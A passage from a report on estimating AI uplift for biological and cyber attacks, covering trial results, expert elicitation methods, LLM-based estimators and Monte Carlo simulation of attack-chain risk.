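| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

AI helped most with cell culture when measured in added points, but most with RNA quantification when measured by ratio, though it added fewer than four points there. None of the differences was statistically significant among all participants, but the one for cell culture came close ($P$ = 0.059) and was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

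In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the success rate with AI on a "typical" task was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If an analyst applies this ratio, the obvious candidate for $u$, to three stages, the combined uplift is 2.9, with a range from 0.4 to 18 if all three share the same coefficient. In the same statistical model, the estimate for completing the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

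Part of the gap probably comes from how the trial counted success. The success rate for each task is a share of everyone in the group, including people who never got to attempt it. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so any help with cell culture also raises the virus production rate, and multiplying the two rates counts that help twice. An attack-chain model needs success rates among those who reached each stage. These are hard to extract from the trial because participants also chose which tasks to attempt and when.

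Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the control group completed the step. A chain that records only success or failure would miss this partial progress. The LLM group also finished cell culture about six days sooner, which an analyst might model as time saved instead of a higher probability of success. Participants who had got further by the end of the eight weeks might have finished with more time, but the trial can't show whether they would have.

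The trial also gives reason to be cautious about expert estimates of uplift. Its planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, while surveyed experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both the planners and the survey respondents overestimated the baseline and the effect. For cloning, the planners' simulations assumed a baseline of 58.5%, about three times what the internet group achieved. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

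Using the 1.42 in an attack model requires several further assumptions. The participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using LLMs. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. The LLMs date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built on LLMs. A trial of this size also cannot show much about rare successes. If AI raised the share of novices who could complete a much harder project from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk would rise tenfold, but 77 people with LLMs would most likely all fail.

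### Trials on plans and on-screen tasks

Earlier trials asked people to write plans. In one, published in 2024 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an LLM as well. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that the trial had 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were ($p$ = 0.64). It used models from the summer of 2023, so its result is out of date. Even for those models, 15 teams were too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Chan and colleagues describe a similar result from OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, in which 100 people took part and any uplift was mild and not statistically significant.

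Later trials by developers have found more uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift in planning the acquisition of biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues report in the same paper as their framework, was much larger than most, with 527 participants who had limited technical training. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI rated each part of the plans and estimated its percentage chance of success.

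These ratings are expert judgements about plans that nobody carried out. The design still appeals to modellers because the ratings look much like stage probabilities with and without AI. Amazon found what it calls material uplift only for radiological scenarios, and biological scenarios showed the least uplift. It then changed the model's training and content filters, and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the threshold.

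To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the rating scale, or 10 points on a percentage scale. A stage whose success probability rose from 1% to 9% would fall short, even though the risk of the whole attack would be nine times higher, so a finding of "no material uplift" is compatible with a $u$ well above 1. A rise from 80% to 90% could qualify, although it would increase the risk by only an eighth.

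Tasks done entirely on a computer show the largest effects. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On one set, about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, a ratio of 5.4, which is far above any in the laboratory trial. Experts without LLMs scored 22.2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at similar troubleshooting. People in the laboratory trial could also use o3, but it did not help more of them complete the core tasks.

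The comparison suggests that an analyst should not use a written test to set $u$ for a physical stage. It doesn't show that 1.42 is a ceiling. LLMs working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people may gain more as they learn to rely on the models, or as the models do more of the work themselves. Chan and colleagues mention a later analysis, according to which trials of this kind understate the risk because people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. They also advise against comparing the uplift estimates from these studies directly, since the studies measured such different things.

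### From a benchmark to one stage probability

Where no trial exists, a modeller can ask experts what an AI model's benchmark score implies about risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one stage of a cyber attack on a large company in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group that has completed the earlier stages successfully develops and deploys malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the baseline for this chance at 25%.

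The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, and ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. They picked five, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. In a two-hour online workshop, experts estimated, for each of the five, the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the LLM could solve. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it with the others and then revised it.

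The estimates were 30% to 35% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% for an LLM that could solve nearly everything in the benchmark. Relative to the 25% baseline, the second range is a ratio of 1.6 to 2.6, or an odds ratio of 2 to 5.6. The paper describes the effect of the models of the time as an uplift of "5-10%", meaning percentage points. A reader who took that as a relative increase would raise the estimate from 25% to at most 27.5%.

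Very few people produced these numbers. Seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two for misreading it. The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. For the fourth puzzle, final estimates in one group were between 55% and 60%, while both experts who answered in the other said 33%. The group with higher estimates thought that many criminal gangs have limited skills and would gain a great deal from an LLM that could solve such puzzles. The other group thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware development is messy, and that few people know how to use an LLM well for it. Both groups had seen the same information about the puzzles, so more scores of this kind would not have resolved the disagreement, but trials that measure the stage itself might.

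The experts also assumed that the attackers had access to the LLM, whether by getting round its safeguards or by holding a copy. A model of real attacks has to add the chance of that. If a share $a$ of attackers have access, the stage probability is

$$a \times p_{\text{AI}} + (1 - a) \times p_{\text{baseline}}$$

If a rate would rise from 25% to 35% with every attacker using the model, it rises only to 30% when half of them have access. This assumes that attackers with access are no more skilled than the rest. If the more skilled attackers are the ones with access, the analyst needs a separate chain for each group.

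### Carrying a measured effect to another attacker

Analysts need a rule for applying even a perfectly measured effect to people with a different baseline. In the laboratory trial, AI raised the success rate for cell culture from 55.3% to 68.8%. An analyst might want to apply this effect to attackers who would pass a comparable stage 5% of the time without AI, and to others who would pass it 90% of the time.

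| What the analyst carries over | Baseline 5% | Baseline 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio (1.25) | 6.2% | impossible (112%) |
| Points added (13.6) | 18.6% | impossible (104%) |
| Odds ratio (1.79) | 8.6% | 94.1% |

For the weaker attackers, the estimates differ threefold, and the trial doesn't show which is right. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology training may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They expect states to gain less in relative terms because their baseline is high, though a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and good equipment. Hong and colleagues found no differences by prior experience in biology, but their participants were all near the bottom of the range.

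An uplift coefficient also depends on the comparison group. In the laboratory trial, the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines, so the trial measured the effect of AI compared with no AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may instead want to know how much it adds to the models people already have. If existing models multiply a stage probability by 1.5 and the new one multiplies it by 2, both relative to no AI, the new model raises the probability by a factor of only about 1.33 over existing models. An analyst who takes a baseline from recent attacks, some of which already involved AI, and multiplies it by 2 will count part of AI's help twice.

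Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers usually compare a model with what people can find on the web, and that Anthropic's October 2024 policy specified the web as of about 2023. They suggest also comparing with specialist textbooks when the attackers are technically skilled, and taking account of the risks from other LLMs. They warn that existing risk is not a sufficient excuse for adding more. A fixed baseline, such as the web of 2023, captures risk that accumulates across releases. If five successive releases each multiply the risk by 1.2, each may look harmless when compared only with the one before, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.5.

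## How guesses become probability distributions

Most baselines and uplift coefficients begin as one person's answer to a question. Suppose an interviewer asks a security specialist how likely a criminal gang is to pass a certain stage with an AI model's help, and she says 10%. That answer doesn't show whether 3% or 40% would surprise her, so to run a simulation, the analyst also needs a range from her, a probability distribution over that range, and a rule for combining it with other specialists' answers. These choices can change the result more than revising the 10% would.

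### Four questions and two rounds

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements and ranges from experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that several AI risk modellers have adopted. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer, learn what the others answered, and answer again.

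In the form that Murray and colleagues use, each expert starts alone and answers four questions about every input:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes it harder for experts to settle on a number and then add a thin margin on either side. Experts also choose their own confidence level, which the protocol's designers recommend to reduce overconfidence. Suppose the specialist answers 5%, 50%, 10% and 80%.

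The organisers then collect everyone's answers and reasons and look for large disagreements. In a group discussion, facilitators with good forecasting records question the experts about their reasoning. Afterwards each expert answers again alone, without having to agree with the group or change their mind. The organisers aggregate only these second answers.

The procedure is demanding for participants. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for their study of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine accepted. The model had ten inputs, and each needed estimates for five levels of AI capability, making 50 sets of answers per round. To shorten the list, the researchers skipped inputs with a baseline probability of 85% or more, where AI could add little. Even so, one expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it,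 and another gave the same answer for all five levels.

### From three numbers to a curve

People asked for a typical value tend to report the mode, the value they consider most likely. Expected harm depends on the mean, which can be much higher. The specialist's guess of 10% is near the bottom of her range of 5% to 50%, so the true value could be much further above her guess than below it.

The PERT distribution turns three such numbers into a curve. It takes a minimum $a$, a mode $m$ and a maximum $b$, and its mean is

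$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

With 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the mean is (0.05 + 0.4 + 0.5)/6, or 0.158, well above the best guess of 0.1.

PERT is a stretched version of the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and therefore suits probabilities. A beta distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and can be symmetrical or lean heavily to either side. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and, when both parameters exceed 1, its mode is $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+\beta-2)$. Murray, Quarks and colleagues fit beta distributions to stage probabilities and PERT distributions to quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers.

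The figure of 0.158 comes from treating 5% and 50% as absolute limits, but the specialist was only 80% confident that the truth lay between them. A beta distribution with $\alpha$ = 1.32 and $\beta$ = 3.88 allows for values outside that range. It peaks at 0.1, has a mean of 0.25, and puts about 80% of its probability between 0.05 and 0.5.

So an analyst could reasonably take 0.1, 0.158 or 0.25 as the chance of passing a stage from the same interview. If four stages had identical answers and independent errors, the expected chance of passing all four would be 0.0001 using the best guesses, 0.0006 using the PERT means and 0.004 using the beta means. When Murray and colleagues use PERT, they avoid the misreading by choosing $a$ and $b$, which can lie outside the expert's range, so that the curve matches the stated confidence.

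### The shape is also a guess

Sometimes an expert will give only a range. Suppose the specialist says that a probability is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1 and declines to pick a best guess. Three common curves fit that statement:

| Shape | Median | Mean | Chance that the value exceeds 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 50% |
| Log-uniform | 0.01 | 0.021 | 15% |
| Lognormal, with the range as its 90% interval | 0.01 | 0.027 | 13% |

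A uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely, which is reasonable for a narrow range such as 0.3 to 0.5. Over a range this wide, it assigns 91% of the probability to values above 0.01. That implies a strong opinion, which the person who gave the range claimed not to have.

A log-uniform distribution gives each factor of ten between its limits the same probability, so here half its probability is below 0.01. It suits an expert who is sure of the limits but doesn't know the order of magnitude. If the limits are $a$ and $b$, the mean is $(b-a)/\ln(b/a)$.

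With a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Values near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale are more likely than those at its ends, and a tail extends beyond the range on each side. This shape arises when many independent factors multiply together, so it is a common choice for financial losses and numbers of victims. It is awkward for probabilities because it has no upper limit, and in this example about one draw in 2,000 would exceed 1.

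The specialist said nothing that determines whether to use a log-uniform or a uniform distribution. If three stages of a chain had this range and independent errors, switching all three from log-uniform to uniform would multiply the expected chance of success by 13.

The confidence level matters just as much, although experts may give it little thought. If 0.001 to 0.1 is a 90% interval, the lognormal mean is 0.027. The mean rises to 0.05 if the same range is an 80% interval and falls to 0.02 if it is a 95% interval.

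Murray and colleagues mention the lognormal as an option for costs but prefer to use only PERT distributions for simplicity. A PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, which the damage from attacks may exceed. They expect their method to underestimate risk where rare, enormous losses account for much of the total, and would model those losses separately.

Part of this problem comes from the question the experts are asked. They estimate average harm per successful attack, and their ranges express epistemic uncertainty about that average. An expert could be nearly certain that the average is close to $1 million while knowing that single attacks cost anything from $10,000 to $1 billion. If one expert gives a range for the average and another gives a range for individual attacks, their answers look comparable but describe different quantities.

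### Combining the experts

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to average them. If one expert says 0.1 and another says 0.5, the average is 0.3, which neither believes, and the model no longer includes their disagreement. The kind of average matters when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. For estimates of one in a million and one in 100, the ordinary mean is about one in 200, almost entirely because of the higher estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is one in 10,000.

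Another way is to keep each expert's curve and form a mixture. Each run of the simulation picks an expert at random and draws from that expert's curve. If the experts disagree sharply, the combined curve has two humps.

In a multi-stage model, the computer can pick a new expert at every stage or keep one expert for the whole run. Suppose one expert gives 0.1 for each of four stages and another gives 0.5 for each. If the computer picks a new expert at every stage, the expected chance of passing all four is $0.3^4$, or 0.008, the same as from averaging the two experts' estimates first. If it keeps one expert per run, the expected chance is the average of $0.1^4$ and $0.5^4$, or 0.031, nearly four times as high.

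Murray, Quarks and colleagues use one expert's estimates throughout each run. This makes sense because an expert who overrates attackers at one stage probably overrates them at the others, and mixing experts within a run would let those errors cancel. The arithmetic is the same as for the mixed group of skilled and unskilled attackers, except that here nobody knows which expert is right.

Giving every expert an equal chance also lets one person with extreme views dominate the mean. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the "classical model" to give more weight to experts who estimate better. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of structured elicitation methods, lists it alongside IDEA. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each one, they state a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert's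 ranges are honest and well judged, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from those proportions at least as much as the expert being scored did. For example, two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, two true answers fall below the range, two fall above it, and the other six split evenly around the median. For the second, all ten fall inside the range, five on each side of the median. Cooke's standard approximation gives them scores of about 0.10 and 0.55, respectively.

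An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. Murray, Quarks and colleagues did not weight their experts this way, so the expert who gave identical answers for all five levels of capability counted as much as everyone else.

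### Calibration for rare events

No one has a track record of predicting catastrophic AI-assisted attacks, so calibration evidence has to come from other subjects. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, point to evidence that structured methods improve judgements, and present a case study from natural resource management, where someone can often measure the answer. Good performance there, or on Cooke's test questions, is some reason to trust an expert. But someone who accurately estimates how many companies paid a ransom last year may still be very bad at distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

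Even a long record of forecasts would be weak evidence of whether such small probabilities are accurate. Suppose an expert assigns a probability of 0.1% to each of 300 independent events, and the true probability is 1%. There is a 5% chance that none of them happens, and the expert would then look accurate despite being wrong by a factor of ten. If one event does happen, that is still weak evidence of error, because there would be a 26% chance of at least one event even if the 0.1% estimate were correct.

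The laboratory trial in the previous section is one of the few relevant cases where experts made predictions and then saw the results. Their forecast of the LLM group's success rate was about five times too high, even though they were estimating an ordinary probability in a short trial with no attackers and no secrecy.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues looked for a substitute in the experts' own answers. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less sure and should give a wider range. They measured this with a rank correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of that expert's best guesses from the group's average. A score of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as the distance grew. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some apparently took disagreement into account and others hardly did.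 The measure can't detect an error that the whole group shares.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They gave him a model with 12 probabilities and changed three of them, rewriting the reasoning to match. He objected to all three. However, they had warned him that the model might contain false values, and he did not always correct them fully. In one case they had raised a most likely value from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. He may have believed 60% was right, or seeing the false figure may have raised his estimate.

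### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios with dozens of inputs each would need thousands of estimates, far more than volunteer experts could supply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues therefore tried using an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They wrote five profiles of security specialists, such as a leader of simulated attacks with experience at large companies, and had the model answer as each one. The model first analysed a benchmark task, then estimated how much access to an AI capable of that task would help the attacker. The general instructions that Murray and colleagues published for this kind of estimator include a warning to the model that it has been overconfident in the past.

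On the ransomware model, the LLM's probability estimates were within 6% of the nine human experts' estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The five simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did.

The match on probabilities is encouraging but easy to overstate, because both groups saw the same baselines and a probability that starts at 0.7 has little room to rise. Quantities have no ceiling, so they are a harder test, and the two groups' estimates of them differed. These differences compound because the model multiplies the quantities together. For example, if the estimates of attackers, attempts and harm were each 70% lower, expected harm would be about 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than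 ten times the LLM's.

An earlier test by the same researchers found that the LLM's estimates resembled those of the more cautious of two groups of human experts, but nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The low spread is a reason for caution, because five profiles written for one model do not provide independent opinions. A second round, which usually helps human experts, did not noticeably improve the LLM's estimates.

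The LLM also handled ranges badly. In some scenarios it replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more symmetrical one. Suppose the baseline is the specialist's 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, read as absolute limits, and the estimator judges that AI makes no difference. If it leaves the best guess at 0.1 but gives a range of 0.05 to 0.15, the PERT mean falls from 0.158 to 0.1. The model's output would then show AI reducing the attacker's chances by more than a third, though no person or LLM had judged that it did. Murray, Quarks and colleagues give this narrowing of ranges as one reason why some of their scenarios showed AI lowering the risk.

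### Asking for the parts or for the total

An analyst could instead describe an AI system to the experts and ask how much yearly damage they expect from its misuse, without estimating each part of the attack-chain model.

Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer, because an expert who estimates a total has to weigh many considerations at once. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to protect and researchers decide what to measure. Three studies from 1988 to 1996 found that people judged better when they estimated the parts, though none dealt with AI-assisted attacks.

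One reason to ask experts for the total directly is that multiplying fixed inputs ignores how the inputs affect each other. If an attack becomes more profitable, more people will attempt it. Defenders who lose money will spend more on protection, attackers will run out of easy targets, and governments may step in. An expert estimating the total can roughly allow for these effects, but a model with independent inputs can't, however careful the estimates are. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of 1,000 yearly attempts from 1% to 2%. The model predicts 20 successes instead of 10. If the higher success rate also doubles the number of attempts, there will be 40, and if defenders then cut the success rate to 0.5%, there will be 10 again.

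Modellers have found that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, but this is a weak reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on every part and still disagree about the total, some of them must reject how the model combines the parts. Reporting only the model's total would hide that disagreement, because the total depends on a structure the organiser chose.

Experts who disagree about a total may be answering different questions. One may be picturing small gangs attacking shops, while another pictures a state attacking a power grid. Narrow questions can separate real disagreement from differences in interpretation, but experts who estimate separate stages may still each imagine a different method of attack. Murray and colleagues point out that the combined estimates may then not describe any coherent attack.

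To find out which stage matters most, an analyst has to ask experts about each stage. But for the size of the total, there seems little reason to trust the product of the stage estimates over a direct estimate from the same experts, since the product leaves out factors they know are important. Asking for both would show how much the method affects the result, but few projects can afford it. The ransomware study alone took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

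*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and 187 co-authors, 2026) reports the largest recent study to ask experts directly for probabilities. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries took part in three rounds of a Delphi study covering 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms.

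MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if current practices continue. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average stayed above 10% for five, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24.

These figures need the same scrutiny as the estimates in an attack chain. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be 10%. The categories do overlap, so the answers imply a chance somewhere between the two. But experts' reluctance to give very low numbers could have raised all their estimates, as it does with any long list of alternatives. A few high answers can also raise the mean substantially.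 If one expert in ten says 50% and the rest say 2%, the mean is 6.8%.

The study can't be used to check any single attack chain, because its question was much broader. Its category for weapons and cyberattacks includes chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as hacking. It covers states as well as criminals, and financial damage alone can count as catastrophic. A chain usually covers one type of attacker and one type of attack over one year. A 10% chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 2.1% a year, which is about 14 times the 1 in 670 in this report's first invented example. Both figures could be right if there were about 14 separate attack chains as likely as that one.

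## How the simulation runs and what its output means

Once every input has a distribution, the rest is arithmetic that fits in a spreadsheet. For a chain with AI assistance, the steps are:

1. Draw a number of attempts per year, and a probability for each stage, from their distributions.
2. Draw the uplift coefficient, either once for the whole chain or once for each stage.
3. Multiply each stage probability by its coefficient, and replace any result above 1 with 1.
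4. Multiply the stage probabilities together and then by the number of attempts. This gives the rate $r$, the expected number of successful attacks per year.
5. Store $r$, along with the rate that the same draws give without uplift.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times, often 10,000 or more.
7. Sort the stored rates and read off the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the mean.

To get the yearly probability of at least one success, the analyst converts each stored rate with $1 - e^{-r}$.

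One run might draw 250 attempts, stage probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, and a coefficient of 2 for all three stages. Without AI, the rate is 250 × 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.0015. With AI, the stage probabilities double to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rate is 0.012.

### A three-stage example

The following inputs are invented and describe no particular attack. They are all lognormal and independent, so readers can check the simulation with a calculator.

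| Input | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Probability of passing each of three stages | 0.02 | 0.0067 to 0.06 |
| Uplift coefficient per stage | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3 |

The uplift range starts below 1 because AI can also mislead an attacker. The simulation gives these results:

| | Median rate | 90% interval | Mean rate | Average yearly probability of at least one success |
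| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.0008 | 0.00004 to 0.016 | 0.0042 | 0.0040 |
| AI, one shared uplift draw | 0.0027 | 0.00007 to 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| AI, a separate draw per stage | 0.0027 | 0.0001 to 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The medians are simple products. The baseline is 100 × 0.02³, or 0.0008, and uplift multiplies it by 1.5³, or about 3.4.

For the intervals, note that each input's range extends the same factor above and below its median: 10 for attempts, 3 for a stage and 2 for uplift. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 1, 0.477 and 0.301. When independent lognormal inputs multiply, the squares of these logarithms add. For the baseline,

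$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3 \times 0.477^2} = 1.297, \qquad 10^{1.297} \approx 20$$

so the interval runs from a twentieth of 0.0008 to twenty times 0.0008. Three separate uplift draws add 3 × 0.301² under the root, which widens the factor to 25. One shared draw adds (3 × 0.301)², three times as much, and widens it to 38.

If $F$ is the resulting factor, the mean is

$$\text{median} \times e^{s^2/2}, \qquad s = \frac{\ln F}{1.645}$$

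where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. For the shared draw, $s$ is 2.21 and the mean is 11.6 times the median.

The cap in step 3 applies in about one run in 75,000 here, so it hardly affects these figures. If the stage probabilities are higher, or the model includes alternative routes or several experts' curves, the shortcut fails and the analyst needs the simulation.

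The last column is lower than the mean rate because a year with three successful attacks counts three times toward the rate but only once toward the chance of at least one. In the shared case, about 0.4% of runs have a rate above one success per year, and these runs account for most of the gap. Averaging the rates before converting to a probability would give 0.031 instead of 0.022.

### Shared and separate draws

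The attacker, the AI and the experts' stated ranges are the same in both AI rows. The median rises 3.4-fold in both, but the mean rises 7.5-fold with a shared draw and 4.4-fold with separate draws.

To see why, suppose the coefficient is either 0.75 or 3, with equal chances. A single draw shared by all three stages multiplies the rate by either 0.42 or 27, for an average of 13.7. With separate draws, a low value at one stage often offsets a high value at another, and the average is 1.875³, or 6.6.

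Nuclear analysts face the same problem when they estimate the failure rates of similar pumps from one set of records, because any error in the records affects every estimate. The NRC's 2017 guidance on uncertainty calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation and tells analysts to use the same sampled value for every such pump within a run. Ignoring the correlation makes the mean and spread of the results too small. If two pumps share a failure probability with a mean of 0.001 and a lognormal 90% interval extending a factor of 10 either side of the median, the mean chance that both fail is about seven in a million, even if the pumps never break for the same reason. Sampling each pump's value separately would give one in a million.

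The guidance warns against confusing this link between estimates with common-cause failure, in which the events themselves are linked. For example, bad maintenance can break two pumps together, but relying on the same records for both pumps links only the estimates. An attack model may need to correct for both kinds of link, the first because attackers differ in skill and the second because of errors in judging how much AI helps.

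The choice between shared and separate draws should therefore depend on why the uplift is uncertain. A shared draw makes sense if the uncertainty is about how well criminals can use AI systems in general, and separate draws make sense if it is about unrelated details of each stage. Most real cases probably lie between the two, and an analyst can represent them by multiplying a shared coefficient by one specific to each stage. If each coefficient contributes half the variance of the product's logarithm, the mean in the example is 0.024.

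The baseline involves the same choice, though it's easier to miss. The example draws the three stage probabilities independently. If one source of error shifted all three together, the median would stay at 0.0008, but the baseline mean would rise from 0.0042 to about 0.016. Murray and colleagues handle known shared causes, such as attacker skill, by adding a common "parent" that determines the stages' values. They mention copulas, formulas that link inputs without modeling the cause, but leave them out for simplicity.

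Because step 5 stores both rates from the same draws, the analyst can divide the rate with AI by the rate without it in every run. The ratio's 90% interval is 0.42 to 27, and AI lowers the risk in about one run in six. If the analyst instead ran two independent simulations and paired their results at random, AI would appear to lower the risk in a third of the pairs. Most of those apparent reductions would come from differences in the draws for attempts and baseline stages, which have nothing to do with AI.

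### Why the mean and the median differ so much

In the shared case, the highest 5% of runs account for 71% of the mean, and the highest 1% account for 45%. Without the highest 5%, the mean would fall from 0.031 to about 0.009.

Ordinary inputs can produce the runs at the top of the output. A typical run at the 99th percentile has around 790 attempts, stage probabilities of 0.032 and an uplift coefficient of 2.6. Each value is inside its 90% interval, yet together they give a rate of 0.46, about 170 times the median. An analyst who dismisses the top of the output as a freak result is therefore also rejecting combinations of values that the experts called plausible.

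In this case, the mean is higher than the results of 87% of the runs. According to the NRC's guidance, the means in typical reactor assessments fall between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For the ransomware model, Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that with the human experts' estimates, more than three-quarters of the runs gave a risk below the mean.

Their charts of uplift can look odd for this reason. Each bar's height is the mean risk with AI divided by the mean baseline, while the error bars show the middle half of the AI results, also divided by the mean baseline. In the three-stage example, the bar would stand at 7.5, above the error bars, which would run from 0.15 to 2.9. The calculation is correct, but those error bars don't show a range for the uplift. The middle half of the paired ratios runs from about 1.4 to 7.9.

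A well-known example comes from astronomy, where researchers estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven uncertain factors. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) drew each factor at random from the estimates in the literature. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, with 30% of the distribution below one. Someone who saw only the mean would think an empty galaxy almost impossible.

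Sandberg and colleagues also use a toy example to show how best guesses can mislead. The chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an average of 100 stars with intelligent life and practically no chance that there are none. When the simulation draws the factors from their ranges, the average is still 100, but the galaxy has no intelligent life 21% of the time.

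The toy example also shows that medians don't generally multiply. Each factor has a median of 0.1, but the median of the product is about 0.09 in a billion, roughly one-eleventh of the product of the medians. In the three-stage example the medians did multiply, because the inputs were independent and lognormal and the cap almost never applied. Means multiply whenever the inputs are independent, whatever the shapes of their distributions. No such rule holds for modes, the most likely values, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues call it statistically unsound to combine experts' modes directly.

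### Which figure to report

The mean is the right figure for expected harm. If $H$ is independent of the rate, mean deaths per year equal the mean rate times the mean harm per success. An analyst with nine scenarios can also add their mean losses to get the mean total, which generally doesn't work with medians.

The NRC compares means with its safety limits, partly because it wrote the limits with means in mind and partly because a mean partially reflects the spread of a distribution. It also cautions in its guidance that no single figure can fully describe a distribution. Relying on the mean is a more serious problem in an attack model, because the mean depends heavily on the highest values, where experts know least and the analyst's choice of curve matters most.

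The analyst considers the true rate as likely to be above the median as below it. The median therefore reasonably describes the middle of the analyst's beliefs, and it changes little if someone redraws the tails. But a decision based on the median alone would ignore most of the expected harm. In the shared case, it would mean planning for one success in 370 years when the average rate is one in 32 years.

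The fair probability for a bet that at least one attack will succeed next year is 0.022, the average in the last column of the results. Both of the previous figures are slightly off for this purpose.

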